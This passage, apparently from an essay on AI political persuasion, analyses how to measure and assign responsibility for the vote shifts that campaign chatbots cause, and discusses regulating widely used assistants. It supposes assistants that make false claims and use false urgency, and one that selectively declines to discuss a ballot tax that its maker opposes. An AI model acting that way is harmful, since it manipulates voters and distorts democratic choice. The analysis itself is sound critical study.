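25 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.8

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.0 points, so the result is inconclusive. The 35 percent is just as uncertain, because the 4.0 points are also an estimate. The false claims may have contributed anywhere from none to about 70 percent of the shift. An operator could fairly say that the experiment didn't prove the false claims mattered, but not that it showed they were harmless.

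To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 1.4 points at the 5 percent significance level, she would need this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1.4² ≈ 5,000

Even with 5,000 people per group, the same results would leave the share between 12 and 56 percent. She could save money by adjusting for the answers people gave before the campaign. If their first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 15 points, and about 1,800 people per group would give the same precision.

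Removing the false claims also shortens the assistant's case, and that alone could weaken it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed unable to notice inaccurate claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

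A fourth group would help. It would use a copy in which engineers have replaced each false claim with a true one of similar length. If that copy also moved people by 4.0 points, the claims were no more effective for being false. The investigator would then have less reason to discount the 1.4 points, since true claims would have moved voters just as much, but the operator would still be accountable for the false ones.

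### Shares that don't add up

An assistant may have more than one objectionable feature. Suppose this one also uses false urgency, and the investigator tests all four combinations of the two features. The table shows how much each combination changes support.

| | With false urgency | Without false urgency |
|---|---|---|
| With false claims | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Without false claims | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Removing only the false claims reduces the shift by 1.4 points, or 35 percent. Removing only the urgency reduces it by 1.0 point, or 25 percent. Removing both reduces it by 1.8 points, or 45 percent, so adding the separate figures would overstate the illegitimate share of the shift as 60 percent. Some voters changed their minds only because they met both features. Removing either feature reverses their change, so the sum counts them twice.

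The shares can add up to more than the whole shift. In an extreme case, an assistant falsely claims that the village clinic is about to close and that tonight is the last chance to register to vote, and neither claim moves anyone without the other. Removing either claim then eliminates the entire shift, so each has a share of 100 percent. If either claim alone would have persuaded a voter, removing just one makes no difference, and the shares add up to too little.

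To decide how much of a shift to question, the investigator should compare the full assistant with a version that has none of the objectionable features. In the table, this difference is 1.8 points. The separate figures are more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

A court might still want shares that add up, for example to divide a fine between the two companies that added the features. It could calculate them by averaging each feature's effect over the two possible orders of removal. Removing the false claims takes away 1.4 points if they go first and 0.8 if they go second, for an average of 1.1. The average for the urgency is 0.7, and the two add up to 1.8. Economists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the part of the effect that needed both features evenly between them, but the experiment doesn't show that an even split is fair.

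### Several companies behind one reply

Several parties can contribute to a single campaign text message. CBS News describes campaigns that supply speeches and press releases to a chatbot vendor called Convos, sometimes through a consulting firm that shapes how the chatbot behaves. The chatbot runs on the same kind of language model as Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT. If it sent a misleading message, the campaign, the consultant, the vendor and the model's developer could each blame another.

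On some accounts, manipulators offer reasons they think are bad. Noggle points out that these accounts are hard to apply to campaign advertisements, because several people are involved in them. He considers whether everyone involved must think the reasons are bad, or a majority, or only the final decision maker or the person who delivers the message.

None of these works well for a chatbot. If everyone has to think the reasons are bad, one sincere volunteer can clear the whole campaign. A majority vote would give a junior designer as much weight as the campaign manager. No human approves each reply, so there may be no final decision maker, and the chatbot may have no opinion of the reasons it gives. Even if tests showed that the chatbot had functional intent, because it switched to whatever worked on each voter, a court would still have to decide which company should pay.

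It seems better to judge each party by what it knew and what it could have changed. A campaign that supplied a false budget figure is responsible for it, even if the chatbot repeated it in its own words. If the figure was correct and the model changed it, the developer and the vendor bear more responsibility, especially if earlier tests had shown the model doing this.

An investigator can also test the parts separately. Suppose a model with a slight lean moves people by 1 point without the operator's instructions, and those instructions move people by 1 point when given to a neutral model. Used together, the model and the instructions move people by 4 points. Two of those points come from the combination, so neither the developer nor the operator can clear itself by showing that its part does little alone. The operator could have tested the finished assistant before launch, and the developer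 could have tested the model with the kinds of instructions operators commonly use.

Someone can be answerable without being to blame. A developer who tested carefully and missed an unusual interaction may deserve no punishment, but could still have a duty to fix the assistant and tell the people who used it.

### Many assistants with the same lean

Responsibility is harder to assign when many assistants lean the same way and nobody planned it. Suppose voters are evenly divided among ten assistants, and each one raises the yes vote among its own users by 2 percentage points. The measure passes with 51 percent, but would have failed with 49 percent without the assistants. If just one assistant had been neutral, the yes vote would have fallen by 0.2 points and the measure would still have passed. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its product alone didn't change the result, even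 though the ten products together did.

Galbraith worried about the total effect of advertising, which also can't be seen by examining advertisements one at a time. Noggle suggests that an environment full of nudges might similarly change people's underlying preferences, even if no single nudge does.

Human persuaders also influence voters in large numbers, but their leans often cancel out because they work for opposing sides. AI assistants' leans may vary less, because the assistants learn from much of the same text and companies may choose similar people to rate their replies. Suppose each of ten assistants leans by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. The average of their leans has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points if the leans are independent, but 3.6 points if each pair has a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, having ten assistants offers hardly more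 protection against an overall lean than having one.

If the companies had no common plan, there is no conspiracy to punish, and it would be unfair to hold one company responsible for the full shift of 2 percentage points. Each is still responsible for its own contribution, as a factory is for its own pollution. A company can't discover the total by testing only its own product, so someone else has to measure it, perhaps a regulator that asks every major assistant the same questions each month. Once the regulator publishes the results, a company that ignores its assistant's lean can no longer claim it didn't know it was adding to a larger shift.

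### Should AI face a stricter standard than a canvasser?

The simplest position is that the same rules should apply to AI systems and human canvassers. If a canvasser may give a voter three good reasons to support the measure, it is hard to see why an AI system shouldn't give her the same three. She needs the information either way, and a rule against AI persuasion might leave her with only leaflets and rumours. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so AI should be compared with what it replaces. They also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. A rule that applied only to AI would therefore do the most harm to campaigns that can't afford professional canvassers.

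Many people do seem to want AI outreach to be treated differently from human outreach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports that people in the United States and Britain judge campaign outreach more harshly if it tries to persuade them, and also if it uses AI. This gives campaigns a reason to be careful, but people can disapprove of a new technology without having a good argument against it.

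One better argument is that a chatbot can repeat an error in thousands of conversations before anyone notices, while a canvasser who gets a figure wrong misleads one street. The political scientist William Gorton, whom Noggle cites, warned in 2016 that reporters and fact-checkers lack the time to follow all the messages that campaigns send to narrow groups. Private chats are even harder to monitor. These problems justify requiring the operator of a large system to check its claims more carefully than a volunteer would, and to keep records that auditors can inspect.

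Another argument is about trust. We expect a doctor, but not a salesman, to mention a treatment's drawbacks, because patients rely on doctors for advice that serves them. Someone who has used an assistant for months to understand her medical letters and tax forms may rely on it similarly when she asks about the referendum. If she does, the assistant should meet the standard of an adviser. A chatbot that introduces itself as working for the yes campaign has no such relationship with her, so she can treat it as she would a canvasser.

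A third reason for strictness is that many assistants' leans have a common origin. Voters can't avoid a shared lean by asking a second assistant, which supports testing the largest systems together.

All three arguments concern what a system does and how many people depend on it. They would apply equally to a newspaper that nearly everyone read or a human adviser with a million clients, but hardly at all to a small campaign's clearly labelled chatbot. They support stricter duties for widely used assistants, but not a general rule that limits AI speech more than human speech.

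The AI's speed is a more difficult case. Campaign chatbots could be limited to human length and pace, a restriction that removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. The rule would be politically neutral and easy to check. But it would reduce the information voters got, and the evidence that speed itself prevents people from thinking is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid replies may leave people less opportunity to find objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', and it didn't. A duty to be accurate seems a better response, because people who hear 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them all.

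### When every conversation was legitimate

Suppose an investigator finds nothing wrong with version A. Its evidence is accurate and balanced, and users accept its influence after reflecting on it. Even if it shifts their opinions by 4 points, or by 10, she has no reason to discount the new opinions, because a campaign is supposed to help voters learn things and change their minds in response.

The company behind version A might nevertheless have too much power. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The best systems could go mainly to governments, corporations and campaigns that are already powerful. Or everyone could have equal access, but power would pass to the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The choice of model can also make a difference. In two survey experiments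 with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least. A developer that let one campaign use its best model and refused the opposing campaign could affect the election result even if every argument was honest.

Influence shouldn't be limited merely because it is large, since newspapers, churches and trade unions have always had unequal influence and a democracy can't penalise people for being persuasive. The concern is who controls it. If a 10-point shift in opinion depends on a decision that one company can reverse overnight, without telling anyone, the public is relying on that company's restraint. No single owner could reverse the same shift if it came from hundreds of independent newspapers and groups.

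Version A's company could abuse this power even without a single manipulative conversation. Suppose the ballot also includes a proposal to tax data centres, which the company opposes. Its assistant explains the clinic measure to anyone who asks, but declines to discuss the tax and refers people to the official leaflet. If a well-informed public would have supported the tax, each refusal benefits the company. A user who asked about the tax would have little to complain about, because she received no false claims, pressure or arguments. An investigator would see the problem only by comparing the subjects the assistant explains with those it declines to discuss.

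This kind of power calls for different remedies than manipulation does. Discounting the votes of people who used version A would punish them for learning something. A government could instead require the company to treat all the measures on a ballot alike, give competing campaigns access on equal terms, and announce any change to its political rules before the campaign begins. It could also make it easier for users to switch to another assistant, but that would help only if the other assistants didn't lean the same way.
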